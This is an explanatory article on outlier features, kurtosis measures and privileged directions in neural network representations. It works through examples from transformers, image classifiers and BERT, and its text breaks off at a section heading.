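# Outlier features and privileged directions in neural network representations

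## Outlier features, kurtosis and privileged directions

An outlier feature is a coordinate of a neural network's internal representation whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates in the same layer. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers for every image, or for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This list is the layer's representation of that input, and many papers call it an activation vector. Each position in the list is a coordinate, and the number of positions is the layer's width, which ranges from a few hundred in small language models to tens of thousands in large ones. Most coordinates in a layer have values of roughly similar size, but in many trained networks a few are at least ten times as large as the rest, and they are the same few for almost any input. Some papers call these coordinates outlier dimensions.

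One reason to study outlier features is that they make quantization, the storage of a network's numbers in few bits, less accurate. While working on quantization, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (*LLM.int8()*, 2022) found coordinates up to 20 times larger than the others in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The most common quantization scheme multiplies all the numbers in a block by the factor that brings the largest to 127, then rounds to whole numbers. Suppose that ordinary values are around 1. If the largest value is 3.4, an ordinary value becomes about 37 and rounding does little harm. If the largest is 20, the ordinary value becomes about 6, and if the largest is 2,000, it rounds to zero and its information is lost.

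The other reason has to do with interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. When a coordinate stands out so much, it is natural to ask what it represents. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) also asks why the large values sit on single coordinates at all, since nothing in the design of a transformer seems to favour one coordinate over another, or over a mixture of several.

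### The residual stream, normalization and Adam

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. It then alternates between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every block as "reading" from a running vector, called the residual stream, by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it by multiplying the block's result by another matrix and adding the product back in. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far, so whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. A large value that appears in one coordinate early on can therefore persist through most of the network without later blocks adding it again.

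Between the stream and the blocks sit normalization layers, which rescale a representation to a standard size. Early transformers normalized the output of each block, whereas modern ones normalize the input ("pre-norm"), as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. Two versions matter here. For a vector $x$ of width $d$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ taken over its coordinates,

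$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that scale and shift each coordinate separately. Both versions divide every coordinate by a number that depends on all of them, so an outlier affects even blocks that ignore its own coordinate. In a vector of 1,000 coordinates of typical size 1, a single value of 2,000 raises the root mean square from 1 to about 63, and normalization shrinks all the other coordinates 63-fold before $\gamma$ is applied.

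The optimizer is the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as each weight increases. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by a fixed multiple of the negative gradient. Most transformers use Adam or a variant instead. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and changes the weight by an amount proportional to $m/(\sqrt{v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large gradients.

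Adam scales each coordinate separately, so its update depends on the choice of axes. If two weights have gradient (3, 1), then on the first step $m/\sqrt{v}$ equals 1 for both, and Adam changes both by the same amount, along the diagonal. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along one of them, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0) and Adam moves straight along it. Plain gradient descent would take the same step with either set of axes.

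### When an axis can be special

A basis is a choice of coordinate axes, and the same vector has different coordinates in different bases. A basis is privileged if the statistics along its axes differ from those along randomly chosen axes. Operations that act on each coordinate separately are a natural place to look for the cause.

The clearest case is an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applied to (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the choice of axes, a network with a ReLU is tied to the axes on which the ReLU acts. Ferrando and colleagues contrast this with a purely linear network, $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. Inserting a rotation $O$ and its inverse between the matrices,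 $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$, changes the intermediate representation but not the output. The nonlinearity removes that freedom, which they argue makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. It does not guarantee that each neuron represents one thing.

In a transformer, such nonlinearities act inside the feedforward blocks, where they privilege the hidden neurons, but not on the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noted in the 2021 paper that a residual stream without nonlinearities is unusual, because even ResNets, the image-recognition networks with the most similar design, apply them to the residual stream or wherever layers access it.

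The consequence for transformers takes one line of algebra. Let $R$ be any rotation, and let a block read the stream $x$ through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and write to it through $W_{\text{out}}$. Replace every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}R$, every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $R^{\top}W_{\text{in}}$, and treat the embedding and the final output matrix likewise. The stream is now $xR$ instead of $x$, and each block receives

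$$(xR)(R^{\top}W_{\text{in}}) = xW_{\text{in}},$$

exactly what it received before. The network computes the same function with entirely different numbers in its residual stream. If training had no reason to prefer one of these equivalent networks, a large feature would lie in some arbitrary direction and contribute only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each coordinate.

Normalization complicates this slightly. RMSNorm divides by a quantity that depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change, so it works identically in any rotated basis if a single learned scale replaces the vector $\gamma$. The parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$ act on each coordinate separately, but one can fold them into the matrix that follows. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) but no individual coordinate. The architecture therefore favors particular directions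 weakly at most, though training may favor some more strongly. Adam works weight by weight, and Elhage and colleagues came to suspect it after training transformers in rotated coordinates. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training, is another candidate. According to the LessWrong post *dropout can create a privileged basis in the relu output*, some transformers use it in places, such as after attention, where nothing else would align features with the axes.

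### Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

To find out whether a basis is privileged in practice, Elhage and colleagues wanted a number that did not depend on a hand-picked cutoff for what counts as large. They chose kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the square of the second. For one representation $x$ with mean $\mu$ over its $d$ coordinates, in the form that Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, write out,

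$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Kurtosis rises when a distribution has heavy tails, because raising coordinates to the fourth power lets a few large ones dominate the numerator. Doubling the vector doesn't change its kurtosis, since the numerator and denominator both grow sixteenfold. A Gaussian (normal) distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

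An unprivileged basis should also give a kurtosis of 3. If the axes have no special role, the argument goes, each feature in the representation points in a random direction. A standard way to draw a random direction in $d$ dimensions is to draw $d$ independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This works because such a vector is equally likely to point in any direction, which is not true for most other distributions. So the coordinates of a random direction look, up to scale, like a sample from a Gaussian. A representation is a sum of several such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Scaling Gaussians or adding independent ones gives another Gaussian, so the coordinates of the whole representation should also look Gaussian, with kurtosis 3.

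This holds on average. The kurtosis of a single Gaussian vector with 1,000 coordinates usually falls between 2.7 and 3.3, so Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens. In a language model with 200 million parameters, they found values far above 3 across the layers. When they applied one fixed random rotation to the same representations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The rotation preserves all information, lengths and angles, and changes only how the representations are oriented relative to the axes. The excess kurtosis must therefore have come from their orientation relative to the original axes.

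A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. If every feature had its own axis and the strengths of the features followed a Gaussian, the basis would be as privileged as it could be, yet the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, though their reason is an intuition about what networks represent and not part of the proof. They expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and sparse features have heavy tails.

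### A worked example

Kaul and colleagues use a simplified model of a transformer's representation, a vector of 1,000 coordinates, each drawn from a standard Gaussian, with 20 added to one of them. That coordinate is the outlier, and the rest are ordinary "informative" values.

Before the addition, the squares average 1 and the fourth powers average 3, so the kurtosis is 3. The outlier adds 400 to the sum of squares, which raises their average to 1.4. It adds about 162,400 to the sum of fourth powers, while the other 999 coordinates together contribute about 3,000, so the average fourth power rises to 165.4. The kurtosis therefore rises from 3 to 165.4 / 1.4² ≈ 84. Subtracting the mean, which is only 0.02, changes this by less than half a unit.

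Kurtosis is far from linear in the added value. By the formula that Kaul and colleagues derive for this model, an added value of 5 raises the kurtosis only to 3.6, 10 raises it to 11, and 100 raises it to about 825. It is highest when one coordinate has all the magnitude. This maximum is exactly the width, 1,000, without subtracting the mean, and 998 after subtracting it. Near the maximum, making the outlier ten times larger barely changes the kurtosis.

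A random rotation spreads the outlier's 20 units of length over all the coordinates, typically contributing 20/√1,000 ≈ 0.63 to each, with either sign. Each coordinate is then the sum of two Gaussian parts with total variance 1.4, so the kurtosis returns to about 3. Kaul and colleagues work through a special rotation that adds the same 0.63 to every coordinate. Their formula subtracts the mean, which removes this shift, so the kurtosis is again 3.

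The rotated vector still has a component of about 20 along one direction, which accounts for 400 of the 1,400 units of squared length, but that direction no longer coincides with an axis. This is why people speak of privileged directions as well as privileged bases. A privileged direction is any direction, on an axis or not, that receives much larger projections than average or matters much more to the output. Kurtosis over coordinates detects only privileged directions that lie close to an axis and receive large projections. Finding the others requires a list of candidate directions and a way to score them, such as the importance score for the singular directions of the output layer, discussed in connection with CLIP and Llama.

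### Several measures with one name

Papers on outliers report "kurtosis" for quantities with different baselines and different ranges. The one above looks across the coordinates of a single vector. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, average over inputs first. For $n$ inputs, with $X_{\alpha,j}$ the value of coordinate $j$ on input $\alpha$, they compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate,

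$$s_j=\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_{\alpha}X_{\alpha,j}^2},$$

and then the kurtosis of these sizes, without subtracting a mean:

$$\text{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This measure has a minimum of 1, when all coordinates are equally large, and approaches the width $d$ when one coordinate dominates. A layer of perfectly Gaussian representations therefore scores 1 on this measure and 3 on the other measure. A reader who applies the benchmark of 3 here would take a value of 2 as a sign of unusually light tails, when it indicates unequal coordinates.

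Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. Some statistical software returns excess kurtosis by default, labeled simply "kurtosis", and the difference matters a good deal when the kurtosis is close to a Gaussian's.

The fourth quantity is the kurtosis of a single coordinate's values across many inputs, which measures how rarely the coordinate is active. If the coordinate is zero on most inputs and takes some fixed nonzero value on a fraction $p$ of them, its kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p))-3$. This is 1 for a coordinate active on half the inputs and 98 for one active on one input in a hundred. The kurtosis does not depend on the size of the fixed value, so a coordinate can have high kurtosis even if its values are tiny compared with those of its neighbours.

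He and colleagues also use the max-to-median ratio, which is more directly related to the problems outliers cause in low-precision arithmetic. It is the largest absolute value in a vector divided by the median absolute value, averaged over inputs (or summarized by the median or maximum). Its minimum is 1, when all values have the same magnitude, and it has no upper limit, so it keeps growing where kurtosis levels off. For a Gaussian vector of width 1,000, it is about 5. In He and colleagues' experiments, the ratio correlated highly with their kurtosis measure.

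Two invented layers of width 1,000, each run on 1,000 tokens of Gaussian noise, show how much these measures can differ. The first layer adds 20 to one fixed coordinate on every token, while the second adds 2,000 to that coordinate on only one token. The table gives the kurtosis across inputs for that coordinate alone.

| Measure | No outlier | Upper limit | 20 on every token | 2,000 on one token |
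|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis across one vector, averaged over tokens | 3 | 998 | 84 | 4 |
| Excess kurtosis, same data | 0 | 995 | 81 | 1 |
| Kurtosis of root-mean-square sizes (He and colleagues) | 1 | 1,000 | 83 | 640 |
| Kurtosis of the one coordinate across tokens | 3 | 998 | 3 | 998 |
| Max-to-median ratio, averaged over tokens | 5 | none | 30 | 8 |

The layer with the rare, enormous value looks almost normal by the per-vector measure, because the average includes 999 ordinary tokens and only one odd one. The same layer looks severely distorted by the measure of He and colleagues. Kurtosis across tokens reverses the ranking of the two layers and does not detect the steady outlier at all. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula and average in the same order. Width also matters, because it limits how large a vector's kurtosis can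 be. Kaul and colleagues report a kurtosis of 1,657 for the first token in a model of width 2,048, which no vector of width 1,000 could reach.

The oldest measure used here is a simple cutoff. Dettmers and colleagues count a value as an outlier if its magnitude is at least 6, and a coordinate as an outlier feature if such values occur in it in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. They chose 6 because handling every value of at least that size separately in 16 bits stopped their 8-bit models from losing accuracy. They chose 25% so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have exactly one outlier feature (the next most common candidate occurred in only one layer), and chose 6% in the same way. These choices were sensible for their models, but a cutoff in absolute units depends on the overall scale of the representations, which differs between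 models. He and colleagues object to scale-dependent measures because only the relative sizes of the values cause problems in quantization.

The additional conditions greatly reduce the count. Dettmers and colleagues found at most 7 outlier features in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues used only the cutoff of 6, without the conditions on layers and positions, and found 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. Because the criteria differ, these counts don't show that the smaller model had more outliers.

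### Constant and varying outliers

Size alone says little about what a coordinate does. A coordinate that reads 20 on every input carries no information about the input, however large it is, because nobody could tell two inputs apart by looking at it. One that reads +20 on half the inputs and −20 on the other half carries a full bit. The two have the same root-mean-square size, and in the worked example both would give a kurtosis near 84. The mean square of a coordinate is the sum of its squared mean and its variance across inputs,

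$$s_j^2 = \mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2,$$

and the measures of size register only the total. If nearly all of it is $\mu_j^2$, the outlier is nearly constant. If a large part is $\sigma_j^2$, the outlier varies and can carry information, though whether later layers make use of it is a further question.

A network may still depend on an outlier coordinate whose value is constant. The next block multiplies the representation by a matrix $W$, so a fixed value of 20 in coordinate $i$ always adds 20 times the $i$-th row of $W$ to the result, like the bias $b$ in a linear layer $y=xW+b$. Normalization makes this equivalence approximate, because it divides the 20 by a number that varies somewhat from token to token. Deleting such a coordinate can ruin a network, just as deleting its biases would. A large drop in performance after deletion is therefore poor evidence that the coordinate represented anything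 about the input.

A better test is to replace the coordinate with its average. If the network performs as well as before, the value was working as a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, tried both zero and the average for four extreme values in Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 text sequences, with a standard deviation of 141, or under 6% of the mean; for a value of median size, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Setting the four values to zero raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their means left it at 5.47, which shows that these four values act as biases.

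The evidence is weaker for the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues found. Almost all of them were either always positive or always negative. Their means are therefore well away from zero, which suggests a sizeable constant part, but a coordinate that ranges between 10 and 60 is also always positive and could carry plenty of information.

### Massive activations

The values that Sun and colleagues replaced are massive activations, which many discussions conflate with outlier features. By their definition, a massive activation is a single number, at one coordinate on one token, whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer. An outlier feature is a whole coordinate, expected to be large on most tokens. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur in only two coordinates, and only on the first token of the text and on the first full stop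 or line break. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the layer are massive activations.

Sun and colleagues checked whether outlier features and massive activations occur in the same coordinates. They used a version of Dettmers and colleagues' criteria, counting a feature as an outlier if its magnitude was above 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which was a coordinate with massive activations.

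The separation may not be this clean in every model. Kaul and colleagues describe coordinates in GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, that are large on all tokens and most extreme on the first. They therefore report kurtosis separately for the first token and for the rest. In the model of width 2,048 mentioned above, kurtosis averaged 1,657 on the first token and 352 on the others. A massive activation on the first token could account for much of the first figure but not for the second, because their formula computes each token's kurtosis from that token's coordinates alone.

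A massive activation is nearly constant when one compares first tokens across texts, which is the sense in which Sun and colleagues call it a bias. Within a single text, however, the same coordinate drops from about 2,500 on the first token to ordinary values on the next, so it marks the first token very clearly. Its variance would therefore be huge if computed over all tokens but very small if computed over first tokens only.

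## Convolutional image classifiers: whether single units are special

Researchers argued about special axes in image classifiers years before they measured outlier features in language models. They disagreed about whether a single coordinate matches something a person can name, such as a dog or a striped pattern, more often than a random mixture of coordinates does. Most of these classifiers were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter, or unit, produces an activation map, a grid with one value per location. The layer's representation at any one location is the list of values from all its units, so each unit is a coordinate.

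### Szegedy's random directions

Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they share. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that this practice assumes the units form a distinguished basis, and they tested the assumption. Let $\phi(x)$ be a layer's representation of image $x$, and let $e_i$ be the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The usual method is to find the images with the largest $\langle\phi(x),e_i\rangle$, which is the value of unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the images with the largest $\langle\phi(x),v\rangle$, where $v$ is a random direction that mixes all the units.

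They did this with a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and with AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier of photographs, using images held out from training. One MNIST unit responded most to digits with a rounded lower stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the photographs selected by a unit or by a random direction also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole, and that individual units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

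Szegedy and colleagues' evidence was a few rows of pictures, which they judged by eye. The test was also rather easy to pass, because the images furthest along any one direction share a large component, and a trained classifier tends to give similar representations to similar images. Some resemblance is therefore likely for any direction. As they acknowledged, the top images also don't show how the unit or direction behaves on all the other images.

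### Counting concepts before and after a rotation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the visual judgment with a count in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labeled "black", "leg" and "cat".

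The method treats each unit as if its job were to mark where a concept appears. For unit $k$, it finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all the images. It then enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region labeled with concept $c$, the score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area that either covers, summed over images:

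$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this "intersection over union" exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal area reach it by sharing only about 8% of their pixels. But it is well above chance, since a mask covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would score at most about 0.005. Each unit gets only its best-scoring concept, and the layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

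Bau and colleagues also had human raters check the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, the raters had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units, compared with 91% for labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The measure is therefore most trustworthy in conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues later rotated.

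For the rotation test, Bau and colleagues used a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They drew a random rotation $Q$ in 256 dimensions and replaced the conv5 representation $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, so that each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%. If all directions were equally meaningful, the rotation would have changed which concepts were detected but left their number about the same. The researchers also applied partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which turn the space by a fraction $\alpha$ of the full angles. The count fell further as the rotation grew.

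The rotation doesn't change accuracy, because the rest of the network can undo it exactly, as with the rotated residual stream. The lost concepts must therefore have depended on the choice of axes.

This result is evidence against the claim by Szegedy and colleagues, which Bau and colleagues had taken as their default hypothesis. Both groups compared units with random directions, but Bau and colleagues scored each direction on a whole labeled dataset, where a direction whose top ten images look coherent can still score badly. After the full rotation, the number of matched concepts was still a fifth of what it had been, so some random directions do match concepts, and the rows of pictures from 2013 may well have been genuine examples. But those pictures could not show that such directions are as common as meaningful units. The count is of distinct concepts, though, so it would also fall if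 several rotated directions matched the same one.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found in the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that rotation lowered the count in both networks they tried. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched the concept better than the best direction in the rotated layer did.

These results don't show that the units are the best possible directions. A unit can pass the test for "cat" and also respond to cars, because the method keeps only its top label. Units that respond to several different concepts, called polysemantic units, are common. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes some in a classifier's later, fully connected layers, including one whose synthetic image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), polysemantic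 neurons are a main reason researchers prefer to work with directions, since researchers can often find a combination of neurons that encodes a single feature. This is compatible with the rotation test, which compared the units only with random combinations.

### What ties representations to the axes

The rotation test shows that learning favored individual units, but it does not show why. The activation function is the obvious candidate, since functions such as ReLU act on each coordinate separately. But in an ordinary network, the activation function's axes are the same as the coordinate axes, so we cannot tell which of them the representations follow.

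Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by building activation functions that act along a chosen set of directions instead of along the coordinates, training networks with them, and checking where the representations ended up. The networks were small, fully connected autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a middle layer. Bird trained them on MNIST and on CIFAR, a set of small photographs.

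The measurement rotates a unit vector, the "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane spanned by two of the chosen directions. At each angle, it records the fraction of representations whose cosine with the spotlight is at least some threshold, often 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If the representations cluster around the chosen directions, the fraction rises each time the spotlight passes one of them. If they point in all directions equally, the fraction stays flat and close to zero. In 24 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a billion falls within 26 degrees of a given vector, so even a modest peak is informative.

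Bird removed other possible causes of alignment. He used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, drew the initial weights from a Gaussian, and left out normalization. He also put no activation function before the middle layer, so its values were not confined to a box whose corners and sides might themselves create a pattern.

Before training, the fraction was very low at every angle. After training, it peaked at the directions along which the activation function acted. In a network with 10 middle units, Bird repeated the measurement with random directions, which gave no signal, and with the ordinary coordinate axes, which gave only a small peak that was not aligned with the axes. He considered that peak insignificant. The alignment therefore followed the activation function. Single units stand out in ordinary networks because the activation function is applied to each unit separately.

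The experiment is a good test of this cause, but it provides little evidence of how much this cause matters relative to others. Bird deliberately left out Adam and normalization, and real classifiers are much larger and convolutional. The alignment was also uneven. The peaks included around 90% of the dataset in some planes but close to zero in many others. He found individual directions that seemed to respond to sky and water, to vehicles or to eyes, but he picked these by hand and calls the interpretations subjective.

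Alignment with the axes does not by itself produce outlier features. With ordinary axes, a cosine of 0.9 means one coordinate holds at least 81% of a representation's squared length, so that representation has high kurtosis. But different inputs can align with different axes. If the inputs are spread evenly across the axes, every coordinate has the same root-mean-square size, and He and colleagues' measure equals 1, its minimum. An outlier feature requires the same coordinate to be large on most inputs, which Bird's method does not test.

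### DORA: units with unusual behavior

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "outlier" in yet another sense. It searches image models for units that behave unlike the others in their layer. These outliers respond to unusual things, and their values need not be large.

For each unit, DORA starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it activates the unit strongly. It then feeds several such images back into the network and records the average response of every unit in the layer. This gives each unit $i$ a list of responses $r_i$, and the distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

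$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\cos(r_i,r_j)\right)}.$$

Two units are close if the images made for one affect the layer in the same way as the images made for the other. A standard outlier-detection algorithm then flags the units that lie in sparsely populated regions, usually the most extreme 1%. A coordinate with the value 20 on every image would not be flagged for its size, because it would add the same large entry to every unit's list of activations and make all the units look more alike.

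Bykov and colleagues suspected that some of the flagged units had learned artifacts of the training data. They examined a 512-unit layer of the classifier ResNet18, where the images made for unit 154 contained shapes like Chinese characters. To test this unit, they compared its responses to ordinary photographs and to copies with random Chinese watermarks added. The AUC, which is the probability that a watermarked image activates the unit more than a clean one, was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. ImageNet has no watermark category, but many photographs of cartons carry watermarks, and the network had apparently learned to use the connection.

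They found similar units in two other classifiers, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. One DenseNet unit, which they found only after raising the cutoff from 1% to 3.5%, detected Latin text with a score of 0.84. It still scored 0.81 after they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, so a hospital that adapts a public model could inherit such a unit. In a ResNet version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but legitimate concepts. This model's unusually large coordinates are a separate matter.

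DORA thus selects units that a person must then inspect. In a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained one network on 200 categories of photographs and the 10 MNIST digits, then tried to identify the digit outputs from the distances alone. With the algorithm and distance they used on the public models, the AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.53 for a distance based on ordinary correlation. They note that the method would miss an artifact that affected much of a layer, because the affected units would no longer be unusual.

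### Heavy-tailed weights and adversarial examples

Kurtosis entered the study of image classifiers through work on adversarial examples, which are images with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify them. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained MNIST networks with a penalty that pushed units into the flat parts of their activation functions, where a small change in the input should have little effect. They tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the network's error. Their convolutional network kept 98.45% accuracy, while one trained without the penalty fell to 5.62%.

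The weights of the fully connected networks that they analyzed had much higher kurtosis than usual: most were near zero and a few were very large. Nayebi and Ganguli argued that such weights could give protection of their own, even in a linear classifier. Suppose that two classes have perpendicular weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, that the classifier picks the one with the larger dot product with the image, and that the image is $w_1$ itself. The attack adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of each entry of $w_2-w_1$, and it succeeds when

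$$\epsilon>\frac{\lVert w_1\rVert_2^2}{\lVert w_2-w_1\rVert_1}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. For vectors of length 1, this sum is larger with many small weights than with a few large ones. With 10,000 pixels, weights that all have absolute value 0.01 can give a threshold of 0.01. If each vector has a single nonzero weight, the threshold is 0.5. In simulations with less extreme weights, Nayebi and Ganguli found that heavy tails raised the threshold by almost 40% relative to Gaussian weights. But the image is $w_1$, so heavy tails also lower its average absolute pixel value, and part of the increase comes from expressing the threshold as a multiple of that average.

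Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained fully connected networks with the same penalty. In the sigmoid network, the computed gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so the attack left them unchanged and accuracy stayed at 96.6%. They then made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, which barely changed the activations but gave usable values. The resulting images reduced the original network's accuracy to 1.7%. With a similar correction, the attack reduced a ReLU network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

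Brendel and Bethge's networks also had heavy-tailed weights, so such weights were not enough to protect them. Nayebi and Ganguli had also tried stronger, multi-step attacks, but those follow gradients too and could have failed for the same reason. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not be certain that their attack would defeat the original networks. They also did not test the argument about linear classifiers, which may hold even if it contributes little in a deep network.

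Weight kurtosis differs from the kurtosis of a representation because it describes only the entries of a weight matrix, whereas an outlier feature depends on how those entries combine with the input. Suppose a layer receives 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights are +1 or −1 at random. The weight kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. If one unit happens to have only positive weights, its value is 1,000, while the other units' values are typically around 32 in magnitude, and the weight kurtosis is still about 1. In Brendel and Bethge's ReLU network, both weights and activations had high kurtosis. In their sigmoid network, the weights were heavy-tailed but the activations gathered near 0 and 1, which gives a low kurtosis when the two values are about equally common.

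## BERT, GPT-2 and OPT: dimensions the models depend on

Most early work on outlier features in language models studied BERT, its variant RoBERTa, GPT-2, and the later, larger OPT models. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in words hidden from a text, while GPT-2 and OPT learn to predict the next token. To test whether these models depended on their outlier features, researchers set the features to zero and measured how much worse the models performed.

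### Zeroing 48 parameters in BERT

Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ for each coordinate. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for coordinates at which both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were at least three standard deviations from their means in at least half the layers. BERT-base, which has 12 layers and a width of 768, has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. Setting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero at both coordinates in every layer changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but makes both coordinates zero in every layer's output.

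Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) on one task at a time, then zeroed the parameters for the two outlier coordinates, 308 and 381. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. On STS-B, where it rates how similar two sentences are, the score fell from 88.8 to 44.7. Zeroing two random coordinates instead changed the MNLI score by 0.3 points and left STS-B unchanged, on average over 1,000 draws. STS-B depended more on coordinate 308, and MNLI more on 381. Zeroing 308 alone lowered the STS-B score by 23.4 points and the MNLI score by only 2.2, while zeroing 381 alone lowered STS-B by 4.4 and MNLI by 13.7.

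Removing the outlier coordinates also made RoBERTa worse at predicting hidden words. Its cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1.99 to 7.85, compared with 2.00 when random coordinates were removed. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the damaged model filled in "dinner" where the original had "action".

The size of the outlier parameters does not fully explain their effect on BERT-base. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the model's 24 largest biases, wherever they occurred, and the matching scaling factors, cross-entropy rose from 2.30 to 3.42. Zeroing the same number of parameters, 48, in the two outlier coordinates raised it to 4.53. Zeroing these coordinates in the last layer alone did little, and the damage grew as more layers were included, so it matters that the same coordinate is large across layers. The position of the outliers seems to be an accident of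 training, since two published copies of BERT-base have them in different positions and with different signs.

GPT-2 normalizes the input of each block, so Kovaleva and colleagues removed a coordinate by zeroing the weights that write to it. Removing one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

### Token frequency and attention

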